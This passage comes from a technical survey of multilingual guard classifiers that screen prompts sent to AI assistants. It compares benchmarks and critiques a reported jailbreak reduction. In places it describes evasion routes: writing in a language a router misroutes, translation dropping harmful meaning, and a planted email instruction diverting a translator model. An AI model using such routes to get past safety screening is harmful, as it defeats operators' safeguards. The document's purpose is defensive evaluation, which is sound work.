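Switching from strict to loose mode lowers the score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic. The model apparently labels many toxic Arabic prompts controversial when it would label their English versions unsafe. An operator who applied one mode to all users would therefore screen some languages more strictly than others. Loose mode also does better in some cases. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts in English, it scores 82.8 and strict mode scores 68.9. The Qwen Team's reported averages use the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator can't know in advance which mode will do better on live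 traffic.

*OpenGuardrails* gives the same RTP-LX scores as the Qwen Team, so the two reports contain one set of measurements, made by a vendor. The Qwen Team also lists the scores of 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic under its 8B model. Its 4B model scored 91.6 in English and 84.8 in Arabic, and averaged 81.6, barely above PolyGuard's 80.9.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, according to its developers, but Chinese and English make up 49% of its 1.19 million training samples. Another 11 languages make up 47%, and the rest make up less than 6%. For most of the 119 languages, the guard therefore depends on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in general pretraining. Its average of 83.9 for the less common languages suggests that much of that learning carries over, at least for detecting toxic language.

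In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three general models on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. Their guard reports in one reply whether the prompt is harmful, whether the assistant's answer is harmful, which categories each violates and whether the assistant refused. A developer who wants a score for one of these judgments has to find the token that expresses it.

On the PolyGuardPrompts test, PolyGuard's 7B version has an F1 of 87.1 for detecting harmful requests, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard has an advantage here because its training data and the test both come from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. Kumar and colleagues also compared two sizes of PolyGuard on RTP-LX. The 0.5B and 7B versions scored 92.3 and 91.3 in English, but 71.6 and 83.2 in the other languages.

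Generative guards suit operators who need to screen for many kinds of harm in many languages and can run a model of several billion parameters on each prompt. Their categories also let operators respond differently to different harms, such as by giving a helpline number for self-harm and a refusal for fraud.

### Adapting a regional model

A developer whose users write Khmer or Lao can start from a model that already knows those languages and teach it only the screening task. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, did this with SeaLLM, a 7B chat model for Southeast Asian languages. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which PolyGuard also uses. LoRA leaves the model's original weights W unchanged and adds a correction made from two small matrices:

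W_new = W + A·B

SeaLLM represents each token with 3,584 numbers, so a square weight matrix of that width has about 12.8 million entries. Shan and Yang gave their correction a rank of 8, so A is 3,584 by 8 and B is 8 by 3,584. Training adjusts 57,344 numbers for that matrix, or 0.45% of its size. They trained SEALGuard on two consumer graphics cards.

The classifier's input follows the template of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models for harmful content. The template contains a task description, a list of forbidden categories and the user's message. The classifier must begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe", and the system takes the more likely first token as the verdict, with no adjustable threshold.

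For data, Shan and Yang translated 29,604 English prompts into nine languages with Google Translate. They used 5% for training, 5% for tuning and 90% for testing, and kept all versions of a prompt in the same split. The results cover English and the nine other languages together:

| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard, 7B | 97% | 99% | 98 |
| The same method on a 1.5B SeaLLM | 97% | 98% | 97 |
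| SeaLLM 7B without adaptation | 15% | 90% | 26 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 91% | 64 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 96% | 46 |

Based on these figures and the number of safe and harmful prompts in the test, the FPR is about 0.6% for SEALGuard and 2.8% for Llama Guard 3. The third row shows that the ability to process a language isn't enough to screen prompts written in it, since the unadapted SeaLLM received the same instructions and missed 85% of the harmful prompts.

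The lead over Llama Guard is harder to interpret. In both training and testing, all the safe prompts come from the Alpaca dataset and most of the harmful ones from BeaverTails. SEALGuard could have scored well partly by learning to tell the two datasets apart, an advantage Llama Guard did not have. The strong result of SEALGuard's 1.5B version is consistent with this, since PolyGuard's smallest model lost about 12 points outside English on a test from a different source.

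Language also explains only a small part of Llama Guard's misses. With jailbreaks excluded, it caught 59% of the harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other nine languages. The misses in English probably occur in part because its policy and BeaverTails' labels differ on what counts as harmful.

The method is still attractive for an operator in one region. Training required only 1,480 English prompts, each rendered in ten languages, and an open model suited to the region. Before relying on a guard made this way, the operator should test it on harmless and harmful prompts from the same source, preferably the application's own traffic.

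### Guard models that reason before the verdict

Some guard models write an explanation before their verdict. MrGuard, which Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built on 8B and 3B Llama models, writes its explanation in the language of the prompt. In an example from the *MrGuard* preprint, a Hindi prompt is about cheering up a friend by playing a little guitar. The guard writes in Hindi that the message is positive and describes a peaceful activity, and then gives the verdict "Safety: safe".

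The training has three stages. In the first, GPT-4o-mini produces the data. It receives about 30,000 English prompts with their safety labels and writes a reason for each label. It also translates a smaller set into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish and judges the safety of each translation. The developers discard a translation if this judgement conflicts with the original label. For the rest, GPT-4o-mini writes explanations in English and in the target language, which gives about 6,000 non-English examples.

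The second stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce the explanations and the verdicts.

In the third stage, the developers use reinforcement learning with a curriculum of increasingly difficult prompts. GPT-4o-mini writes two variants of each translated prompt, using slang and references to local places, foods and institutions. A translation model converts the variants back into English, and an embedding model measures their similarity to the original. A similarity above 0.85 puts a prompt at difficulty 0, one between 0.70 and 0.85 at difficulty 1, and anything lower at difficulty 2. Training starts with the easiest prompts and adds a harder level in each of the next two rounds.

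The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Four parts add up to the reward:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the verdict has the required form, otherwise −1 |
| Correctness | 1 if the verdict is right, otherwise −1 |
| Support from the explanation | The confidence, between 0 and 1, of a separate encoder that reads the explanation, added if the verdict is right and subtracted if it is wrong |
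| Language | 0, 0.5 or 1, rising with difficulty, to encourage explanations in the prompt's language |

A correct, well-formed answer to a prompt at difficulty 2, with a confidence of 0.9, earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.9. If the verdict is wrong and nothing else changes, it earns 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.1.

Under this measure of difficulty, the hardest variant is the one whose meaning in English has drifted furthest from the original, but a large drift can also make the original safety label wrong. The developers had people check a sample of the synthetic data for this problem.

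On RTP-LX, the F1 scores were:

| Guard | Languages in MrGuard's training | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MrGuard 8B | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| MrGuard 3B | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| GuardReasoner (reasons, trained in English) | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| WildGuard (no reasoning, trained in English) | 65.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (no reasoning) | 45.8 | 45.9 |

The two kinds of guard that reason score highest, and MrGuard's performance also dropped less than the others' on mixed-language prompts. It is less clear how much of this comes from reasoning. When Yang, Dan and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning from MrGuard, its RTP-LX score fell from 89.3 to 84.1. Removing only the curriculum lowered it to 87.0. Every version in that comparison still wrote explanations. A guard trained on the same prompts with verdicts alone would show what the explanations add. GuardReasoner and WildGuard can't provide that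 comparison because they differ in their training data too.

MrGuard's scores on MultiJail and XSafety, all above 92, are also less informative than they look, because flagging too much doesn't lower a guard's score on either set. MrGuard may flag too much. In GPT-4.1-mini's review of the explanations behind wrong verdicts on RTP-LX, 95% of those in English and 70% of those in Hindi mentioned risks that were not in the prompt. The review also found that 8% of the English explanations relied on uncertain cultural assumptions, compared with 45% of the Hindi and 48% of the Japanese ones.

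The explanations also help reviewers, who can see what the guard flagged as wrong. Human volunteers judged 98% of a sample of English explanations faithful, 87% of the Chinese and 86% of the Hindi. But an explanation in Hindi helps only a reviewer who reads Hindi. Without the language reward, the guard wrote mostly in English and its score rose from 89.3 to 89.6. An operator whose reviewers work in English might well prefer that version.

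Reasoning guards are slower because they have to write a few sentences about every prompt, including the harmless ones, before anything else can happen. Their thresholds may also be harder to adjust. The written reasoning already supports one verdict before the guard gives it, so the probability of "unsafe" is likely to be close to 0 or 1, with few prompts in between. Reasoning guards therefore seem best suited to doubtful cases that a classifier using less compute passes on, and to flags that a person will review.

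### Specialists in one language

An operator with users in one country may not need a multilingual model. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, points to large gaps in coverage for medium-resource languages, even though PolyGuard and others now include Polish. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes two encoders, with 124 million and 443 million parameters, that Polish speakers trained for Polish alone.

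Bielik Guard differs from Prompt Guard in its final layer, which has five outputs: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Each output passes through its own sigmoid function, so one text can score high in several categories. Its training labels are also unusual because they record the share of volunteers who chose each category. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, with seven or eight ratings per text. If 66% called a text hateful, the target is 0.66. The score is therefore a prediction of the share of Polish speakers who would object, and an operator can choose a threshold on that basis.

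On real user prompts, 78% of what the smaller model flagged was harmful, and its false positive rate was 0.63%. For HerBERT-PL-Guard, an earlier Polish classifier of about the same size trained partly on translated data, the figures were 32% and 4.7%. The comparison suggests that local data is worth collecting, although the two models also use different categories. But on a set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, nearly all about crime, the smaller model caught only 56%. Its previous version caught 70%, before Wróbel and colleagues corrected its oversensitivity to crime.

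Bielik Guard does not screen for jailbreaks. Its developers excluded them because identifying a jailbreak often requires more context than an isolated snippet of text provides. A Polish bank using Bielik Guard would need a separate classifier to detect them.

The larger difficulty is that a specialist is only reliable if it receives its own language. In a system with separate specialists for Polish, Czech and German, a language identifier usually chooses which one gets each message, and it is another small classifier with errors of its own. Short messages often have no single language. "Hotel Berlin?", for example, is equally good Polish, German and English. A mixed-language prompt could correctly go to either of two specialists, and a romanized prompt may not look like its own language or like English. Attackers also choose which language to write in, and can look for texts that the identifier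 sends to the wrong specialist.

A safer arrangement sends every message to a multilingual classifier, also sends any message that looks even partly Polish to the specialist, and flags a message if either classifier does. If the router misses a Polish message, the multilingual classifier still checks it, and only the specialist's extra accuracy is lost. The drawback is a higher false positive rate, up to the sum of the two classifiers' rates. If the multilingual classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless Polish prompts and the specialist 0.6%, the combined system will wrongly flag at most 2.6%. The case for a specialist is strongest when one language dominates the traffic, because each additional language needs its own data, test set and thresholds.

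### Classifiers on the assistant's activations

In all these designs, the classifier and the assistant are separate models, and one may handle a language better than the other. A classifier that uses the assistant's internal activations as input can narrow this gap, because they already encode whatever meaning the assistant has extracted from the text.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, start by looking for the layer of a model that represents a sentence and its translation most alike. They give the model English sentences and translations, average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, and compute a score for each layer:

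U-Score = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

The U-Score subtracts the similarity between unrelated sentences because some layers represent all sentences similarly. If translations have a similarity of 0.9 and unrelated sentences 0.8, the U-Score is only 0.1. A layer with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.5 and separates meanings much better. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 of 81 had the highest U-Score across 53 natural languages.

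The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers. Verma and colleagues trained it on the layer-57 activations of 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and of translations of those prompts into about half of the languages. The Llama model stays unchanged. It already computes these activations when it processes a user's prompt, so the check adds very little computation.

OMNIGUARD averaged 86.4% accuracy over six multilingual test sets, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard. It also beat a version of PolyGuard that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same languages as OMNIGUARD, when both were tested on other languages. But the average overstates OMNIGUARD's advantage, because four of the six sets must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. A guard that flags almost nothing scored near zero on them. Accuracy on those four sets is therefore effectively recall, and wrongly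 flagging harmless prompts barely affects it. The same guard scored 50% on a set of Ukrainian texts, so about half of those must be harmless, and on that set OMNIGUARD scored 73.1% and PolyGuard 76.1%. OMNIGUARD's higher average may come partly from flagging prompts more readily.

Verma and colleagues also tested 20 artificial encodings of English, such as shifting each letter along the alphabet. The U-Score was much lower for these encodings than for natural languages, and the classifier's average accuracy was 73%, against 86% for natural languages. This result is expected if the classifier can only use information that the model has extracted from the prompt. Accuracy should also fall for a language that the assistant handles poorly, although an attack in that language is also less likely to work.

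This design requires access to the assistant's activations, which in practice means running an open model on hardware that the operator controls. A company that rents its assistant through a programming interface receives only text. It could run a separate open model to obtain activations, but it would then pay for a second large model, and those activations would not directly show how its own assistant represents the prompt. A developer who replaces the assistant must also choose the layer and train the classifier again, because another model's activations mean something different. For operators who run their own model and serve many languages, the design's low cost makes it worth testing alongside a text classifier.

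The name is easy to confuse with *OmniGuard* (2025), a later, unrelated family of guards that reason about text, images, video and audio without relying on another model's activations.

### What "supported" means

An operator may prefer to buy screening as a cloud service. A vendor can call a language supported because the underlying model handles it, because the vendor tested it, or because it has measured error rates to show. Only the last tells a buyer how many attacks the service will miss. Developers of open models differ in the same way:

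| Classifier | Language claim | Results by language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Supports 119 | F1 on prompts in 10, one average for 30 others |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | Evaluated in 8 | One AUC for English, one for a multilingual set |
| SEALGuard | Covers 10 | F1 in each |
| MrGuard | Trained on 5 | F1 in 8, including 3 outside its training |

Microsoft lists eight languages in which it has tested Prompt Shields. This is more useful than a count of supported languages, but a buyer still has to ask for the recall and false positive rate in each language, and the threshold at which Microsoft measured them.

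Some error rates for commercial services come from outside researchers. Kumar and colleagues measured three services that look for harmful content, though not for attempts to override instructions. The F1 scores were:

| Service | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google text moderation | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 80.9 |
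| OpenAI omni-moderation | 87.5 | 74.1 | 82.6 | 66.9 |
| Perspective API | 97.1 | 82.0 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B, for comparison | 91.3 | 83.2 | 93.9 | 86.4 |

Perspective API is best in English on RTP-LX but worst on MultiJail because it scores only toxic language, and a polite request for something dangerous isn't toxic. Google's service lost little outside English and matched PolyGuard on RTP-LX, while OpenAI's moderation service lost 13 points on one set and 16 on the other. Shan and Yang found a larger drop for OpenAI's service, whose recall on harmful prompts fell from 60% in English to 29% in Southeast Asian languages. Both teams found the weakness outside English using different data, so it is probably real, but its size depends on the languages and the test.

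Both papers date from 2025, and a vendor can replace the model behind a service without renaming the service. These scores are a reason to test a service in every language that matters, but a buyer can't use them to judge how well it works today.

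## Translating the prompt first, or comparing it with known English attacks

An operator whose best classifier works only in English can still screen prompts in other languages. The usual way is to translate each prompt and classify the translation. Another is to compute the sentence embedding of the untranslated prompt and compare it with the embeddings of known English attacks. Neither approach needs labelled examples in the user's language, but the translator or embedding model must be able to handle that language.

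Yang, Dan and colleagues found guards such as Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard much weaker outside English. Translating text into English first could help. If the translation preserved the relevant meaning, such a guard could screen any language the translator handles.

### X-Guard's pipeline and results

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built an open screen of this kind for 132 languages. It processes a text in three steps:

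1. A language detector splits the text into sentences or short chunks, identifies the language of each and joins neighbouring chunks in the same language.
2. English text goes straight to the last step. A translation model, mBART-50, turns everything else into English, part by part if the prompt mixes languages.
3. An evaluator with 3 billion parameters reads the English text, writes a short assessment and gives a verdict and a category of harm.

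The original mBART-50 translates about 50 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan fine-tuned it to cover the remaining languages, and because they suspected it had seen too little harmful text to translate such text well. Fine-tuning raised its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages it already covered and from 3.6 to 19.1 in the new ones, so translations from the new languages remained rough.

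The evaluator is a Qwen 2.5 model trained on about 100,000 texts with labels and explanations. A text counted as unsafe if at least two of five existing models judged it so. Reinforcement learning then gave the evaluator one point for a correct label, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong one, and added points for correct categories and proper format. Its assessments are in English, so a reviewer who reads no Nepali can follow them, but they explain the translation rather than the original text.

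The test consisted of 500 texts and their translations:

| Test texts | Accuracy | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 96% | 1% |
| 132 other languages | 70.4% | 65% | 23% |

About 55% of the texts are unsafe, so a screen that flagged everything would reach 55% accuracy. Outside English, X-Guard does only moderately better than that, and it would block nearly a quarter of harmless texts. The evaluator always receives English text, so the weaker performance in other languages must come from the language detector, the translator or the Google translations that make up the test. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

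They also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text, in the languages that Llama Guard supports. The figures are accuracy:

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
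| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard leads in four of the seven languages other than English. Its poor results in French and Spanish are surprising, because machines translate both into English very well. The fault is probably in this particular translator or detector, so a better one might recover much of the loss.

Three features of the test limit what an operator can conclude from it about input screening. The 500 texts are answers from a model whose refusals had been removed, whereas users' prompts are shorter and worded differently. The same jury supplied the labels for training and testing, which favours X-Guard over Llama Guard. No human checked those labels. Upadhayay and Behzadan call the system more of a proof of concept that needs further training and calibration before production use.

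### What translation can lose or add

Translation can make a harmless text look dangerous. Germans wish each other luck with "Hals- und Beinbruch", which literally means "broken neck and leg". In Turkish, "savaş" means war but is also a man's name, and the verb for phoning someone also means to search. If someone types "I'll call Savaş" in Turkish without capitals, the translation can read "I will look for the war". A good translator usually gets such phrases right in a full sentence, but chat messages are short and offer little context.

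Translation can also remove a prompt's harmful meaning. In MultiJail, a translation from English into another language turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and the same kind of error can happen when translating into English. The classifier then receives a harmless sentence and correctly passes it, while the assistant receives the original prompt.

Tone and slang are harder to test because the right translation depends on who is speaking. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes how one word can be an insult from a stranger and a sign of affection within a group. A translator has to choose an English word, and the English classifier then applies its own biases to that word. The paper cites a 2021 test in which four English classifiers recognised only about 18% to 40% of friendly or proud uses of reclaimed slurs as harmless.

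Leaving the text in its original language doesn't guarantee a better reading of tone. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful texts from harmless look-alikes. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, carries over between languages better than vocabulary does. If so, translation would do less damage to a classifier that looks for behaviour, but this is a hypothesis they have not tested.

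A garbled translation can still lead to the right verdict. In one of Upadhayay and Behzadan's examples, a user asks in Maithili about setting fire to local government offices. The translation mentions the Gaza Strip, moving a family's district office and damage to a building's foundations, and the evaluator flags it because of the damage. Translation errors could also add unrelated topics like the Gaza Strip to harmless text, which may explain part of the 23% false-positive rate.

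*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found that general language models used as translators sometimes refused to translate toxic text. The English classifier would then score the harmless-looking refusal instead of the text, so the screen would tend to miss the worst texts. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on translation data lowered its refusal rate in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of texts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

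A simpler remedy is to count a refusal as a flag, but the system then has to recognise refusals reliably. The detector Bell and colleagues used was right in all the German and Thai cases that annotators checked, but in only 40% of the Levantine Arabic cases. Treating its output as a flag could block many harmless Arabic messages.

A general language model used for translation may also follow instructions in the prompt instead of translating them. If an email contains a planted instruction to tell a pirate joke, the model may output a joke, and the classifier never sees the instruction. A dedicated translation model such as mBART-50 is less exposed because it is not trained to follow instructions.

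An operator can test a translator by adapting a check from *CultureGuard*. The paper translated English texts into other languages and back, then used an English guard to label both English versions. A changed label suggests that translation altered something relevant to safety. The operator would use the production translator to translate the texts back into English, then count how many labels change from harmful to harmless and how many change from harmless to harmful. The results will probably overstate the translator's reliability, because text translated from English contains fewer local idioms than text people write themselves.

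### Translated text compared with the original

The most direct comparison of the two routes comes from Bell and colleagues. They collected online comments in 17 languages that people had labelled as toxic or not, and ran small classifiers on the originals and on English translations. They measured AUC:

| Comparison | Languages in which translation scored higher |
|---|---|
| Best translated pipeline against the best classifier trained on a different kind of text | 13 of 16 |
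| One fixed classifier, with and without translation | 12 of 16 |
| Best translated pipeline against the best classifier trained on similar text in that language | 3 of 7 |

The first row slightly overstates the advantage of translating, because Bell and colleagues compared the best result from each route after seeing the scores, and the translated route had more results to choose from. For example, at most one of the eight classifiers supports Kannada, while pairing four translators with four classifiers that read English gives 16 combinations. The second row reduces this problem, and the result barely changes.

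Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translators. It therefore adds most in languages such as Spanish and Russian, where an operator is also most likely to find a good classifier for the untranslated text. Bell and colleagues warn that translation could widen the gap between well-resourced languages and the rest. Retraining Llama as a translator had a similar effect, raising AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more web text, while sometimes lowering it in low-resource ones.

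When Llama 3.1 8B classified the comments itself, however, it was more accurate on the English translation than on the original in six of seven low-resource languages. This fits the result for the unadapted SeaLLM, which missed most harmful prompts even in languages it was trained on.

These results favour translation over a classifier made for other kinds of text. They don't show that translation beats a current multilingual guard such as PolyGuard or Qwen3Guard, since Bell and colleagues tested neither. Toxic comments also differ from prompt attacks, and a higher AUC does not ensure higher recall at 1% FPR. X-Guard's comparison with Llama Guard is between two guard models, but they differ in much more than translation.

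Translating first therefore makes the most sense when the translator is good and no classifier has published results in the language. One English classifier, one safety policy and one team of English-speaking reviewers can then cover many languages, and a correction to the classifier benefits all of them. The case for it is weak when a multilingual guard already handles the language well, because translation adds another model that can fail and delays every non-English prompt. It is also weak for local subjects that the classifier doesn't recognise in English either. An operator can largely settle the choice by running the same prompts, written by native speakers, through both the translation route and the multilingual guard, and comparing recall at the same false-positive rate.

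### Comparing a prompt with known attacks

The embedding method needs no translator or trained classifier. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (April 2026), Alanova, Minko and colleagues store the embeddings of 13,811 English attack prompts in a list they call a codebook. They started with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe in a public dataset, removed duplicates and malformed texts, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models also classified it as unsafe.

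An embedding model called BGE-M3 represents each incoming prompt x as a list f(x) of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. The score is the prompt's highest cosine similarity with any entry c in the codebook C:

s(x) = max f(x) · c, taken over all c in C

The system flags the prompt if s(x) is at least the threshold τ. Because every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

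Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings have only two numbers and that peanut recipes are again forbidden. The codebook has two English entries: A, a request for peanut soup, at (0.6, 0.8), and B, a request to drop all rules, at (−0.8, 0.6). Three prompts arrive in Turkish, and the threshold is 0.75:

| Turkish prompt | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
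| Asks for a peanut soup recipe | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | −0.28 | flag |
| Asks for a tomato soup recipe | (1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.80 | pass |
| Asks if peanut soup is safe with an allergy | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 0.35 | flag |

The first score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The system catches the Turkish request even though the codebook contains no Turkish, which is what the method is designed to do. The third prompt is a false alarm. It shares its subject with entry A, and an embedding may represent subject more strongly than purpose.

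Alanova and colleagues tested the method on four English datasets and on Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations by two systems, Google Translate and the open model M2M100. With BGE-M3, recall at an FPR of at most 1% was:

| Benchmark | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The dataset that supplied the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| 2. Templated prompt injections | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
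| 3. JailbreakBench, varied harmful behaviour | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| 4. Aegis 2.0, the most varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowers the score by 4 to 13 points on the second benchmark, where attackers reuse familiar wording. The kind of attack matters far more, since recall in English falls from 91.9% on templated attacks to 3.3% on Aegis. The method does slightly better in translation than in English on Aegis, so language does not explain its failure there. A codebook can match a known attack in a new language, but it contains little that resembles a new kind of harmful request.

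The choice of embedding model also affects recall at a low false positive rate (FPR) more than it affects AUC. On the first benchmark, with Chinese produced by M2M100, BGE-M3 has an AUC of 0.78 and multilingual-e5-large has 0.73. At 1% FPR, recall is 21.6% for BGE-M3 and 4.8% for multilingual-e5-large.

### The reported 96.2% reduction in jailbreaks

Alanova and colleagues also placed the codebook in front of three assistants and counted successful jailbreaks with and without it. On the first benchmark, successes fell by an average of 96.2%. That drop is hard to reconcile with a recall of 20% to 26%. A filter with that recall would let through roughly 390 of 500 attacks. Successes should then fall by about a quarter at most, unless the filter happened to catch nearly all the attacks that would have worked.

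The appendices give the number of successful jailbreaks after filtering and the success rate among attacks that passed the filter. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of attacks that passed. For Qwen3-4B and the M2M100 Russian translations, 5 successes at a rate of 62.5% mean that 8 attacks passed. The same calculation for the other translations gives 4 to 14 out of 500. The filter therefore flagged 97% to 99% of the attacks, which is impossible at the thresholds that give a false positive rate near 1%.

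Alanova and colleagues do not state the threshold behind the reduction, but they do give a single threshold for all languages, 0.66, which they say approximates an FPR of 1%. On the first benchmark, their results for the full codebook closely match this threshold but show an FPR of 80% in English and 29% to 55% in translation. Even with these high FPRs, recall on translated attacks is only 70% to 91%, so about 45 to 150 attacks would have passed.

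Two explanations remain. The threshold may have been even lower, in which case the filter would block at least 29% to 55% of harmless translated prompts and at least 80% of harmless English ones. Or the 500 test attacks may overlap with the codebook, since both come from the same dataset. The filter would then be matching translations of its own entries, and the reduction would be weak evidence that it can detect new attacks. In either case, the reduction doesn't show what an operator could achieve at an acceptable FPR.

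Applying the same calculation to the other benchmarks, and finding the published FPR at the matching recall, gives these approximate figures for the translated prompts:

| Benchmark | Reported reduction in successful jailbreaks | Translated attacks flagged | Harmless translated prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 97–99% | at least 29–55%, unless the test overlaps with the codebook |
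| 2 | 50.0% | 69–77% | under 1% |
| 3 | 43.7% | 48–70% | 32–46% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 20–27% | 7–10% |

Only the 50% reduction on templated attacks came with a false-positive rate near 1%. Even on that benchmark, the filter caught about 70% of the translated attacks but stopped only about half of those that would have succeeded. With Qwen3-4B and M2M100's Russian translations, 18.8% of all the attacks worked, compared with 31.0% of those that passed the filter, so the filter mostly caught attacks that would have failed anyway. The counts also need checking, because on the first two benchmarks the rows for M2M100's Arabic translations are identical for Llama and GPT-3.5, which is unlikely for two different assistants.

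A larger codebook catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. The score is a maximum, so adding an entry can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. On the first benchmark, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised recall on M2M100's Arabic from 52% to 70% and the FPR from 16% to 29%. In English, recall rose by only 3 points, while the FPR rose by 17 points to 80%. An operator who adds each newly discovered attack to the codebook must therefore recheck the threshold on harmless traffic after every update.

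English has the highest FPR at a shared threshold, probably because harmless English prompts are closer to English codebook entries than their translations are. On this benchmark, Alanova and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.79 for English and 0.73 for M2M100's Arabic translations to bring the FPR near 1%. Multilingual embeddings reduce the differences between languages, but a single threshold still flags harmless prompts more often in some languages than in others.

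A codebook is best suited to catching translations of English jailbreaks that the operator has already seen. Adding a jailbreak's embedding can help catch its translations within minutes, with no retraining. The operator should set a high threshold and, because this will miss most unfamiliar attacks, send every prompt that passes to another classifier. Alanova and colleagues also present the method as a first filter that is insufficient on its own.

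## Building training data for many languages

Translation and codebooks both work around a shortage of labelled prompts in languages other than English. A developer who wants a classifier that works directly in those languages has to make the missing prompts, usually by generating them in English with a language model and then translating them. The developer starts with a written policy, generates harmful and harmless prompts from it, pairs them, translates both prompts in each pair, filters the translations, splits the data and audits the result.

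*HaloGuard 1.0*, which the company Astroware AI published in July 2026, describes each of these steps. The training dataset for its two input classifiers, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, contains about 1.26 million prompts in English and 46 other languages.

### Writing the policy and generating prompts

A language model asked for prompts about "weapons" tends to produce variations on a few typical requests, so the policy must be much more specific. HaloGuard's developers adapted their approach from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and divided 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it, and the words the two share. Under arson, for example, the list includes fire investigation and the word "accelerant". They also varied how the user asks (directly, hypothetically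 or in a role-play) and the level of detail and format the user wants.

The training data needs two kinds of harmless prompts. Boundary cases, such as a business plan to "kill it in the market", resemble harmful prompts and teach the classifier not to flag a prompt for its wording alone. Ordinary questions about cooking or homework keep it from treating anything unfamiliar as suspicious. In HaloGuard's data, 48% of prompts are boundary cases, 17% are ordinary and 35% are harmful.

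Generated prompts also tend to be tidier than what people type, so the developers gave the generator a real prompt from a public dataset, such as WildGuard or ToxicChat, and had it imitate the prompt's length, tone and vocabulary.

### Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one

HaloGuard's main technique is the paired counterfactual, a harmless prompt that shares a harmful prompt's topic and much of its vocabulary but not its intent. If peanut recipes are forbidden, "How do I make peanut soup?" could be paired with "How do food inspectors test soup for peanuts?" A classifier that flags any mention of peanuts and soup wrongly flags the second prompt, so training on such pairs pushes it to classify prompts by intent.

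The developers used nine legitimate angles for the harmless half, including law, history, statistics, journalism and enforcement. Each harmless topic refers to real statutes, cases or agencies, and a check using search corrected errors in about 3% of these references. The developers also applied disguises such as role-play and unusual formatting to both halves, so that a disguise doesn't predict the label.

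Harmful examples matter just as much as safe ones. In an early experiment with their output classifier, described in *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe.

Both halves of a pair should also come from the same generator. When Lenin and colleagues used a different generator for each half, the classifier's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. They suspect the classifier had partly learned to recognise each generator's style. For HaloGuard 1.0, the generator wrote both halves in a single call.

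### Translating both halves

An early version of HaloGuard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with almost complete confidence because its developers had translated only the harmful training prompts.

Suppose half of the English data is harmful and the developer adds 10,000 Chinese prompts, all of them harmful. The classifier can then label every Chinese example correctly from the script alone. If the developer also translates the 10,000 matching harmless prompts, half of the Chinese prompts are harmful, as in English, and the script no longer helps to predict the label. The share of harmful prompts doesn't have to be half, but it should be about the same in every language.

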